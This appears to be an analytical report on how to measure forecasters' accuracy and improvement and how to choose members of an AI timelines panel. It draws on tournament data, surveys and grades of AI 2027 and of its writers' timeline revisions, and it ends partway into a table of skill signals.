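Literature searches found no published estimate of how much forecasters' true slopes vary. The best substitutes come from other fields, where people may change for different reasons. *Adolescent loneliness in the United States* reports reliabilities for symptom scales that most participants completed four times. Depending on the scale, the median reliability was 0.80 to 0.91 for individual levels and 0.21 to 0.37 for individual slopes. Under the formulas above, those figures imply that the standard deviation of true slopes was between a seventh and a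 third of that of levels. The example's threshold of 0.2 lies within that range, so either A or B could come out ahead if forecasters changed as much from season to season as these adolescents did between surveys. Adults forecasting politics probably change less, but that is a guess.

Researchers could estimate how much forecasters' trends vary by comparing each person's change between seasons one and two with their change between seasons three and four. These changes share no season, so neither luck nor random drift can make them correlate. If the people who gained most early on also tended to gain most later, some of them must have had lasting trends.

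With the noise assumed here and a slope standard deviation of 0.2, the two changes in this test would correlate at only about 0.02. Researchers would need around 20,000 forecasters with four seasons each to have a good chance of detecting it, or about 4,000 if adjacent seasons correlated at 0.70. The Good Judgment data contain 9,694 forecasters, and only some took part in all four seasons. A study that checks whether measured slopes vary more than chance would produce would need far fewer forecasters, but it could not distinguish steady improvement from drift.

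Dropout makes any such estimate harder to interpret. Vidal-Piñeiro and colleagues note that the people who stay in a study may differ less in their slopes than the original group did. In a tournament, forecasters who are getting worse may be the most likely to quit, so a low estimate would not prove that most people's skill stays the same.

### Better scores from later forecasts

A trend in a forecaster's accuracy can also be too large to be due to luck and still not reflect a change in skill. A common reason is that the forecaster has started answering questions closer to their deadlines.

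AI models show this effect clearly because their parameters can stay fixed while the news changes. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 230 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. It took each model through a series of past dates and let it search only the news available by each date. In the main version of the test, the model kept no memory of its research from one date to the next, so it could not learn from experience.

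The table shows average Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better. Giving every option the same probability would score 0.771.

| | First third of a question's life | Last third |
|---|---|---|
| Models without research tools | about 0.77 | about 0.77 |
| Models with research tools | 0.670 | 0.606 |
| Prediction market | 0.597 | 0.438 |

The models with research tools improved by about 10%, and all 12 of them improved. Most of the gain came when there was more news to find. Between one date and the next, the average score fell by 0.071 in the quarter of intervals with the most new evidence and by only 0.007 in the quarter with the least. (Ye and colleagues measured new evidence by how much the other models recorded in their notes, so they could miss anything that no model found.)

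A human forecaster who switched from answering early to answering late could show the same rise without becoming more skilled. The size of the rise would depend on the questions. These dates may exaggerate it because Ye and colleagues favoured dates when market prices moved or news was plentiful.

Measured against the market, the models show the opposite trend. They trailed it by 0.07 in the first third and by 0.17 in the last, so their relative accuracy fell while their raw scores improved. The market may have drawn on information outside the news archive, but the models themselves did not change, and whether they appear to improve still depends on the measure used.

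### Adjusting for when people forecast

The scoring rule determines how much a forecaster gains by waiting. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Individual foresight* that a Brier score averaged only over the days since a person's first forecast rewards delay, because later forecasts can use better information. The usual remedy is to fill in the earlier days with the group's average. They consider this only a partial solution, because forecasters can still gain by waiting while the group's average improves.

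Filling in the missing days can also create a false trend. Suppose a forecaster always scores 0.4 below average and forecasts from the first day of a 100-day question. The next season they start halfway through, and the organiser fills in the first 50 days with other people's forecasts, which gives them roughly the average score for those days. They still score 0.4 below average for the other 50, so their relative accuracy rises from −0.4 to about −0.2 even though they have not improved.

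Schuler and colleagues propose a time-weighted Brier score, which counts errors more heavily as the deadline approaches. They reason that forecasting gets easier over time, so a late mistake is stronger evidence of poor judgement than an early one. They tested several versions on 498 Good Judgment questions and preferred one with linear weights, partly because it gave superforecasters better scores than the other rules did.

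That is weak support for the linear version. Superforecasters updated their forecasts unusually often, so a rule that gives more weight to the last weeks of a question would probably favour them. An organiser who needs forecasts long before the deadline may also care most about early accuracy, which this rule weights least.

Under the new scoring, Schuler and colleagues found that probability training and teamwork may not improve foresight. If so, part of the jump in forecasters' accuracy after a course or a move to a team may reflect when they forecast. In that case, an organiser who measured their rate of improvement with ordinary Brier scores would have mistaken that part for growing skill.

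Another approach is to compare each forecast only with what other people thought at the time. Karvetski and colleagues do this with the local crowd median described earlier. This removes most of the advantage of answering late, because the crowd's latest forecasts are based on much the same news. On a question that gets few forecasts, though, the previous 11 could be weeks old, so anyone who happened to forecast just after an announcement would look skilled.

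For an organiser who wants to measure improvement, the most useful adjustment is probably to add a personal slope to the hierarchical model described earlier:

accuracy of a forecast = forecaster's level + forecaster's slope × season + question's average + effect of time remaining + luck

The model also pulls each forecaster's slope toward the group's average, most strongly for forecasters with few results. Correcting for timing and difficulty removes false trends and some of the noise, but not the luck in how events turn out, so a true slope would still be hard to detect in four seasons.

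### Easier questions and less frequent updates

Comparing forecasters with others on the same question removes most of the benefit of moving to easier questions, as long as the other participants are equally good on every question. But a forecaster who moves from election questions that attract experts to sports questions that attract beginners will look more accurate relative to others even if their skill hasn't changed.

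The Effective Altruism Forum post *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* shows how little one small set of questions can reveal about a forecaster. On Good Judgment Open, its author's results on different question sets ranged from the top 0.1% to about the 60th percentile. The best result came from a set of about a dozen questions, on which the author was on the right side of the crowd every time, partly by luck. Someone who saw only the worst result followed by the best would think the author had improved greatly.

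A change in a forecaster's habits can also hide real improvement. In the comments, a forecaster called Linch describes climbing the Metaculus leaderboard in spring 2020 while updating forecasts several times a week. Linch's score slipped after they cut back to about one update every three to six weeks, even though they felt that their sense of probability and knowledge of the subjects had improved in the meantime.

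Which of these should count depends on how the new panel works. If it will ask for a single estimate on a set day, Linch's better judgement matters more than the missing updates. If it will score people daily, the falling trend is accurate. An organiser can separate judgement from updating by comparing forecasts that both people made on the same day, when neither is relying on an old estimate.

### Changes in the pool and in the team

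Dropouts can create a large false trend. In the constructed pool, losing the weakest tenth of forecasters after one season would make everyone who stays appear to get worse by about 0.2, which is twice the standard deviation of true slopes. This apparent fall is the same for everyone who stays, so it doesn't affect a choice between two people from the same tournament, but it matters when an organiser compares slopes from different tournaments or years.

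Real forecasters who leave a survey seem to be weaker at some tasks but not others. Clements (2021), in *Do survey joiners and leavers differ from regular participants?*, studied the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1991 to 2014. An average quarter had 39 participants, of whom between one and two were new and about as many were about to leave. Both newcomers and leavers gave less accurate probabilities for inflation than regular participants did. For growth, Clements found few differences in the probabilities, but leavers' single-number forecasts were worse.

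Clements then allowed for lasting differences between individuals, which in effect compares a newcomer's early forecasts with the same person's later ones. Leavers' inflation probabilities were no longer clearly worse, but the other results were much the same. This suggests that some newcomers do improve, perhaps because few economists have to give probabilities for ranges of inflation before they join. The improvement should end once they have learned the task, so extending the trend would overestimate their later accuracy.

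Newcomers can also distort other people's records. They joined the survey in waves, including in 1995 and 1999. If a wave of beginners lowers the average accuracy for a year, regular participants will seem to improve when the beginners arrive and to get worse as the beginners learn.

The safest comparison is with people who took part in every season under study. This prevents changes in the pool of forecasters from creating a false trend, but it leaves fewer people to compare with, and those who stay may be keener than most.

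A change of team affects only the person who moves, so comparing forecasters with a stable group can't remove its effect. Suppose a forecaster of constant skill joins an elite team after two of four seasons and gains 0.265 in relative accuracy, the average effect of an invitation in the Good Judgment Project. The fitted slope is about 0.11 per season, which predicts a gain of 0.40 over the original level by season five. The true gain is still 0.265 if the forecaster stays on the team. The plain average predicts a gain of only 0.13, and recent form, with the same weights as before, predicts 0.19. The latest score predicts 0.265, apart from luck.

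If the forecaster leaves the team to join a new panel and loses the whole gain, all these predictions are too high, and extrapolation is the furthest off. An organiser who knows about the move can limit the data to seasons with conditions that match the new panel's. But if that leaves two seasons instead of four, the error variance of the slope is ten times as large.

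## Whether past accuracy carries over to AI capability questions

An organiser can limit a candidate's record to seasons that resemble the new panel's conditions, but a panel on AI timelines may have no such seasons to draw on. Most long records come from tournaments about elections, wars and economic statistics, so the organiser has to assume that people who forecast those well will also be good at forecasting how fast AI systems improve. This assumption has some support, since accuracy carried over between regions in the Good Judgment Project and, to some extent, between economic variables. However, superforecasters have several times done worse on AI questions than specialists who had not been selected for accuracy.

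### Todd's scoring of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared forecasts with results from the 18 months up to October 2026. He found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it.

Many of Todd's comparisons come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, through which the Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI. He joined the panel in August 2025, so he could compare his own forecasts with other people's and later with the outcomes. The table gives four of the measures he used. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are sets of hard maths and programming problems. The time horizon, a measure from the research group METR, is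 the length of software task that an AI system completes 80% of the time, where length is how long a skilled person would need.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd: 23% | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by spring 2026 |
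| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the two sets of problems were more optimistic than most of the panel's but still far too low. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. An AI system seems to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have yet to validate the result formally. The panel's experts had expected this sooner than the surveyed researchers, with the median expert giving a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

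Todd scored most of these forecasts before their deadlines. Because the best score on a benchmark can't fall, a forecast for the end of 2026 can be proved too low in July, but it can't be proved too high until the year is over. Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high, but it is still open. Scoring early doesn't explain misses as large as those in mathematics, but it makes the overall tally look more one-sided than it may turn out to be.

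Todd also compares single estimates with outcomes rather than scoring each person's probabilities, so his comparison shows which way a group erred but not how accurate its members were. Company leaders are the hardest to compare with the other groups, because they made public statements and did not answer the panel's questions. Todd's rule for them is that what they expected in six months would happen in six to 18 months. If their estimates are also up to three times too short over longer periods, an event predicted for three years from now could take nine.

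The accuracy of "most forecasters" also depends on which forecasters are counted. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people who answered a survey around the start of 2025, half of whom expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Todd, forecasting some months later, expected only 32% a year after that. The survey's respondents were less accurate on other questions. They forecast 88% on a set of software repairs, where the result was 80.9%, and 62% on cybersecurity tasks, where the result was 82%. They also expected about half the revenue that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached.

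### Superforecasters and AI experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's results support Todd's ranking for earlier forecasts. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the institute asked 169 superforecasters and experts about threats to humanity and shorter-term developments that might be relevant to them. Of the 172 questions, 38 have known outcomes. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the results on four AI measures.

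| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading comprehension) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These figures appear to be the probabilities that forecasters gave to progress at least as fast as what happened. For well-calibrated forecasters, such figures would average about 50% over many independent questions. Both groups therefore underestimated the pace of progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more.

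Over all the resolved questions in the same tournament, though, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. On green technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The median superforecaster's estimate of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air was about 30 times the actual amount, and the median expert's was about 60 times.

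Superforecasters expected less change than the experts in both AI and climate technology, which hurt their accuracy in AI and helped it in climate technology. Part of what carries over between subjects may therefore be a habit of expecting little change, which helps only where change is slow. The blog Astral Codex Ten similarly suggests that good forecasters usually start from the historical rate of an event and adjust it slightly, whereas in AI a big theory, such as the idea that more computing power reliably yields more capable systems, may have worked better. It also reports that some experts disagree. They see the misses from 2022 to 2026 as one large mistake of a kind that good forecasters sometimes make, and they expect performance to return to normal.

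Earlier contests show the same pattern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes forecasts of AI benchmarks that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most. In the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters' predictions were still too low.

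But the order of the groups has since changed on some questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts from April and May 2026 for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.5 hours among superforecasters, 3.4 among experts and 3 among the public. On 8 May, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours. This exceeded the public's median but fell just short of the other two, so Todd's statement that AI had already reached what most people expected is only roughly right for this round.

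Superforecasters also gave earlier dates than the experts for when AI would manage eight-hour tasks (2028 against 2030) and for artificial general intelligence (2047 against 2050, if it comes before 2100). An organiser who left them out in 2026 because they underestimated AI progress in 2022 would be excluding them for an error they may already have corrected. They had not corrected it on every question, though. According to Astral Codex Ten, top forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

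### From groups to individuals

None of these comparisons shows whether a good general record helps an individual forecaster on AI questions, because superforecasters and AI experts differ in both general accuracy and knowledge of AI. The experts could win because they know more, even if a better general record predicts better AI forecasts among people who know equally much about AI. Researchers would need to correlate individuals' accuracy on AI questions with their accuracy on other questions, preferably among people with similar expertise.

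Literature searches found no published correlation between forecasters' past accuracy and their accuracy on AI capability questions. The closest evidence is two individual results in Epoch AI's account. Peter Wildeford, who regularly finishes near the top of forecasting competitions, came 14th of the 421 respondents, and Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third. Wildeford's result is consistent with skill carrying over, and Cotra's with specialist knowledge mattering. But two people's results can't establish either, and the account doesn't list how other experienced forecasters did.

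The 2022 tournament could supply a correlation, because the same people answered questions on AI and on other subjects, but it would be hard to read. In the Good Judgment Project, lasting differences between people accounted for about 4% of the variation in scores on a single question. If that also holds here, an average over four AI questions has a reliability of about 0.13, and an average over 30 others about 0.53. The correlation between two noisy averages is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities:

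expected correlation = true correlation × √(0.13 × 0.53) ≈ true correlation × 0.26

Even if skill carried over perfectly, researchers would see a correlation of only about 0.26. With 169 participants, the margin of error is about 0.15 either way, so an observed correlation of 0.1 would be compatible with both no carry-over and almost complete carry-over.

Some AI forecasting systems have excellent records on general questions, but their accuracy may not carry over to AI capability questions either. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one system won the summer Metaculus Cup and others finished second and fifth. Yet Astral Codex Ten includes the best AI forecasters among those who have underestimated AI progress.

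### How many independent tests a set of AI questions contains

A forecaster's errors on different AI questions are often related, so adding more questions would provide less evidence of skill than if the errors were independent. If AI systems improve faster than expected, they tend to do so on maths, programming and computer use together, so a forecaster who expects slow progress will be too low on all three. Thirty such questions can provide little more evidence of skill than one.

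Suppose that luck contributes an error with variance *s*² to each of *n* questions, and that the errors on any two questions have correlation *r*. The variance of the average error is then

*s*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*

With independent questions it would be *s*² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent questions that would be just as informative:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

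For 30 questions with a correlation of 0.3, this is 30 ÷ 9.7, or about 3. The table gives other cases.

| Questions | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

However many questions the organiser adds, the effective number never exceeds 1 ÷ *r*, where *r* is the correlation between questions. If *r* is 0.3, going from 30 questions to 60 reduces the variance due to luck by only about 4%, compared with 50% if the questions were independent.

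The 0.3 is an illustration, as nobody seems to have published an estimate for forecasters' errors on AI questions. The true value probably depends on the mix of questions. Epoch AI notes that the scores of different models on its five benchmarks are strongly correlated, which suggests a high *r* among benchmark questions. Errors on other AI questions can go in opposite directions. In the survey, people underestimated revenue but overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, an analysis of an earlier competition, found that forecasters underestimated benchmark results and overestimated computing power and measures of research output.

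Comparing forecasters with one another removes only the error they all share. If Daniel expects faster progress than Ruth, a fast year will put him ahead of her on nearly every capability question. An organiser who splits the questions into random halves will then find him equally strong on both. That consistency would be good evidence of skill on election questions, but on AI questions from a single period it could come from one correct guess about the pace of progress. Distinguishing skill from such a guess requires questions from a period with a different pace.

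The direction of a forecaster's past errors matters as well as their size. Some six years after 352 AI researchers predicted 32 milestones in a survey, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that their expectations had been about right overall. Forecasters' accuracy rankings can also reverse depending on which outcome is measured. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark extrapolations and the fast AI 2027 scenario greatly overestimate what AI can do on real research tasks. He writes that the length of internal OpenAI tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than either had implied. Someone who expected slow progress might therefore have a good record on Naam's measure despite a poor one on benchmarks.

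### When events move toward a fixed forecast

A shared pace can also produce a false trend. Suppose an index of AI capability gains 8 points in the first year, 12 in the second and 16 in the third. Ruth predicts a gain of 10 every year, and Daniel predicts 16.

| | Actual gain | Ruth's error | Daniel's error | Daniel's lead over Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 8 | 2 | 8 | −6 |
| Year 2 | 12 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
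| Year 3 | 16 | 6 | 0 | +6 |

Daniel goes from well behind to well ahead without changing his forecast. Extending a line through his three results gives a lead of about 11 points in year four, which is impossible because their forecasts are only 6 points apart, so his error can never be more than 6 points smaller than hers. If the gain falls back to 10, she will lead by 6 again. Like the economists who gained on their rivals in volatile periods, he improved only because conditions changed, but in his case an organiser can check this by looking at the forecasts.

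One real case is AI 2027, a scenario of AI progress leading to superintelligence that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), two of the scenario's writers, compared each number in it with the actual one. A score of 100% means events kept to the scenario's schedule, and 50% means they moved half as fast. In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%, and an update in July raised it to about 75%.

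The scenario's predictions were the same in both months, so its writers' skill can't explain the better grade. More data had come in, and events had moved closer to what the scenario described. An organiser who saw only the two grades might think the forecasters were improving.

The grade also depends on the averaging method. In February, taking the mean over individual predictions would have given 75% instead of 65%, a change as large as the one from later data. Results on single measures varied more. In the scenario, the best score on a software benchmark rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. Lifland and Kokotajlo also graded their own work, though they published the predictions and outcomes for others to check.

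### Revised dates and better forecasts

Forecasters can also change their predictions without becoming more accurate. The AI Futures Project is a useful example because it publishes its reasons whenever it revises its dates. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, and Eli Lifland forecast when AI will reach several milestones. One is the Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would find more valuable than all its human software engineers. Another is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is roughly an AI that could replace all of the company's human researchers.

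| Revision | Milestone | Earlier forecast | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026, Kokotajlo | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 |
| April 2026, Lifland | Automated Coder | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 |
| November 2026, Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI Researcher | 50% chance before 2029 | Likely in 2027 |

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain the April changes. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of METR's time horizons from 5.5 months to 4 because new models had continued the fast trend. He also cut the 80% time horizon he thinks an Automated Coder needs, from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him.

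In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast dates only slightly earlier and wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that better modelling had left them somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of help from AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this implies a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Their most aggressive August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

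The November dates may well be better than the August ones because they use more evidence, but the milestones have not arrived, so neither set can be scored yet. The evidence for the revision is also uncertain. METR would not be surprised by an overall rate anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and that the company redacted the most important data from their report.

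The revisions themselves can be a sign of good or bad judgement. Someone who makes full use of the evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their own next revision, because they would already have made that change. A long run of revisions in the same direction therefore suggests that a forecaster reacts too slowly. The AI blogger TheZvi makes this criticism in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He thinks the November revisions were broadly in the right direction, but that many people were making changes they should have made months before. He also worries that some are now overreacting.

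A forecaster's median date for AGI can move even when they have learned nothing that changes their view of AI. Someone who gives AGI a constant 10% chance of arriving each year has a median date about 6.6 years away. If AGI hasn't arrived after a year, the median is still about 6.6 years away, so the date is now a year later than before.

A group's forecasts can change long before anyone can check whether they have become more accurate. In 2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how large AI's impact would be by 2040, on a scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average forecast rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average moved more and ended closer to the experts', but whether it also moved closer to the truth will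 be unclear until about 2040.

An organiser can get evidence about skill from a revision by scoring the forecaster's old and new views on the same short-term questions. If time horizons double every 4 months, they grow eightfold in a year; if they double every 5.5 months, they grow about 4.5-fold. METR's measurements a year after Kokotajlo's revision should show which estimate was closer, if METR's tasks are still hard enough to measure the best models.

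Todd's account of his own forecasts comes closest to documenting a trend in one person's accuracy. He writes that his forecasts became more accurate after the end of 2025, when he had corrected two mistakes. He had placed his estimates halfway between the slower trend from before 2024 and the faster one since. He had also expected benchmark scores to rise by a fixed number of points, when progress from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as from 10% to 20%. The first correction assumes that the fast trend will continue, which has been right so far, but it would make his forecasts worse if progress slowed. The second reflects how benchmarks behave and should help him whether progress is fast or slow. His results don't show how much of the improvement came from each correction, because he made both at about the same time and few of his later forecasts have resolved.

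### Accuracy beyond a year

Most of the evidence for persistent skill comes from questions that resolve within a year. A 2015 paper by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited by Hindustan Times, found that superforecasters could distinguish what would happen from what wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. That is a large advantage, but a timelines panel needs forecasts for 3,000 days ahead or more, and there is no reason to assume the advantage keeps growing over longer periods.

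The 2022 tournament extends the evidence to forecasts two or three years ahead, where forecasters did less well. Superforecasters and experts easily beat educated members of the public, but individually they failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of their forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule but not that it beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions suited these rules because the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities. On the four AI measures, however, predicting no change would have been a serious mistake.

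There is little other evidence. Astral Codex Ten describes a study of 25-year forecasts as the one encouraging result, and notes that it covers only human forecasters.

Timelines that resolve in decades also depend on judgements that short-range questions barely test. If time horizons double every 4 months rather than every 5.5, they will be 1.8 times as long after one year, a difference that an unusual model or a change in the test could hide. After five years they will be 17 times as long. Kokotajlo's other revision, which cuts the required time horizon from three years to one, is even harder to check, because no benchmark result in 2026 could show whether one year is the right threshold. This revision removes about 1.6 doublings, which at 4 months each brings the date forward by about six months.

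People can therefore agree about next year's benchmarks but disagree by decades about what follows. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued for timelines of several decades. A crucial difference between them is how much they think benchmarks reveal about progress toward machines that can do all human work. In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected such machines after 2030 scored slightly better on the year's questions than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference was not significant.

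The 2022 tournament had a similar result for risks to humanity by 2100, with correlations between short-run accuracy and people's risk estimates all close to zero. Choosing the more accurate participants would therefore hardly have changed the group's typical answer. Nobody can yet tell whether those participants judged the risks better, because the outcomes aren't known. If accuracy is also unrelated to people's AI timelines, an organiser who selects strictly on short-term accuracy may end up with much the same range of dates as one who doesn't.

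The next group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030 and allow a test over eight years, but some of them will provide little evidence of who is more skilled. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%. If he doesn't, their Brier scores will be nearly the same, at 0.0001 and 0.0081. If he does, both groups will score very badly, at 0.98 and 0.83.

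## Choosing forecasters for an AI timelines panel

An organiser who needs a panel now can't wait for questions that resolve in 2030. They have to choose candidates using general forecasting records, short records on AI and whatever the candidates show before their first questions resolve. Researchers have tested parts of this procedure on political questions, but the parts about AI or improvement are mostly inference.

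### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel works

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a useful model because the Forecasting Research Institute has published its design in detail. It began in June 2025 and sends five or six questions about once a month. Murphy and colleagues count 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public in its first three surveys.

The institute chose the experts for their prominence, because it wanted people whom policymakers would be likely to consult. It invited highly cited AI researchers, economists who study AI, staff of AI companies and researchers at policy institutes, and did not require them to have a forecasting record. The superforecasters came through the company Good Judgment, which keeps a list of accurate forecasters. Most had earned the title in the 2011–2015 tournament. The others had done very well on Good Judgment Open,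 a public site that ranks people by how much more accurate they were than the crowd, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*.

Past accuracy therefore counts only for the superforecasters, and none of the recruitment criteria that Murphy and colleagues describe involves improvement in accuracy. Some of the superforecasters may have earned that title ten years before the panel began. When the institute combines the experts' answers, it weights them so that the respondents match the people it invited in characteristics such as age, experience and links to leading AI companies. This makes the results more representative of prominent experts, which is the panel's purpose, but not necessarily more accurate.

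LEAP scores probabilities with the Brier score and single-number estimates by their squared error. For uncertain quantities, it usually asks for a 25th, 50th and 75th percentile and applies the S-score, which penalises overestimates and underestimates by different amounts. If someone's percentiles for a time horizon are 2, 3 and 5 hours and the result is 6 hours, the estimates are too low by 4, 3 and 1 hours. These errors are weighted by 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, giving a penalty of 3.25. Percentiles of 3, 6 and 10 hours would have a penalty of 1.75. The institute adjusts scores for the difficulty of each question and awards prizes for accuracy, on top of a fee of up to $2,000 a year for experts and $1,000 for superforecasters.

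Panellists have to answer all or nearly all the questions and have only a short time to edit their answers. They can't gain much by choosing easy questions or waiting for news, so their scores need less adjustment than most tournament records. But the short editing period makes it impossible to observe how often they would update their forecasts without a time limit.

The institute plans to repeat some questions every year, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests may help distinguish genuine updating from noise. It also plans to tell panellists how accurate they have been and study whether their later forecasts improve. This could provide direct evidence on learning, but dropout may complicate the analysis. 23% fewer experts completed the second survey than the first.

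### A selection procedure

An organiser who wants accuracy more than representativeness could borrow LEAP's shared questions and add the following steps.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Score candidates on shared questions that resolve within months | Tested on political and economic questions |
| Adjust for difficulty and timing | Tested in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition |
| Shrink each candidate's level | Partly tested, as part of the hierarchical model |
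| Add recent form | Tested on AI models' benchmark scores, but inferred for people |
| Use trend only if it predicts held-out questions | Inferred |
| Include AI questions from periods of faster and slower progress than expected | Inferred |

The first step needs enough questions to separate skill from luck. If lasting differences between forecasters account for 3.6% of the variation in scores on single questions, as in the first two years of the Good Judgment Project, an average over 25 questions has a reliability of 0.48. This rises to 0.65 with 50 questions and 0.79 with 100. Most questions should be general, because errors on AI questions tend to be correlated.

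Accuracy on short-term questions may also help predict accuracy on long-term ones. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite Tetlock's earlier study of political experts, which found a correlation of 0.53 between short-term and long-term calibration (how closely probabilities match the frequency of events). The correlation was 0.44 for discrimination (how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't). These figures support using short-term questions to choose panelists, but they don't show that skill extends to AI timelines of ten years or more.

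If all candidates answer the same questions on the same day, their average relative accuracy already accounts for difficulty and timing. To adjust records from other tournaments for these, an organiser needs the hierarchical model. The organiser can then shrink each average toward zero by multiplying it by its reliability. Suppose Daniel averages +0.6 over 20 questions and Ruth averages +0.4 over 100. With the same single-question reliability of 3.6%, their averages have reliabilities of 0.43 and 0.79, so Daniel's estimate falls to +0.26 and Ruth's to +0.32.

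To measure recent form, the organiser can reasonably start by giving newer seasons slightly more weight, and much less weight to seasons before a known change such as joining a strong team. The organiser can check the weights by hiding everyone's latest results and predicting them from the earlier ones. The organiser can also test whether adding each forecaster's trend improves these predictions, and should leave trend out if it doesn't.

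A single panel will rarely have enough people to show whether past improvement predicts later accuracy, so the organiser should ignore improvement by default. Combined results from several tournaments would make a better test. The organiser should also choose the selection rule before seeing which candidates it favours, because trying many weights on a small group will eventually produce one that seems to work.

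The last step keeps one year of fast AI progress from determining who joins the panel. Suppose Daniel averages +0.8 on 30 AI questions from a period of unexpectedly fast progress and −0.6 on ten from a slower period, while Ruth averages +0.1 and +0.3 on the same questions. Daniel leads by +0.45 to +0.15 if every question counts equally, but Ruth leads by +0.2 to +0.1 if the two periods count equally. Counting the periods equally is better for a timelines panel, because the extra questions from the fast period add little evidence of skill.

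Few candidates will have forecasts from both kinds of period. Questions about AI adoption can partly make up for this, since adoption may be slow even when capabilities improve quickly. For example, LEAP's organisers estimated that self-driving cars provided about 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips when the panel began, and the panel's median expert expected 20% by 2030. Someone who expects every AI measure to rise quickly could do well on benchmark questions and badly on questions like this.

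### Signals available before questions resolve

For the first few months, an organiser has to rely on other signs of skill. Atanasov and Himmelstein compared many of them using the 515 Good Judgment forecasters described earlier. They measured each sign on one set of questions and accuracy on another, except for tests and personal details, which don't depend on the questions. In the table, a higher correlation means the sign is more strongly associated with better accuracy. The last column converts the correlation into the chance of picking the better of two random forecasters using that sign, assuming that the sign and accuracy both follow bell curves.

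| Sign of skill | Correlation with accuracy | Chance of picking the better forecaster |
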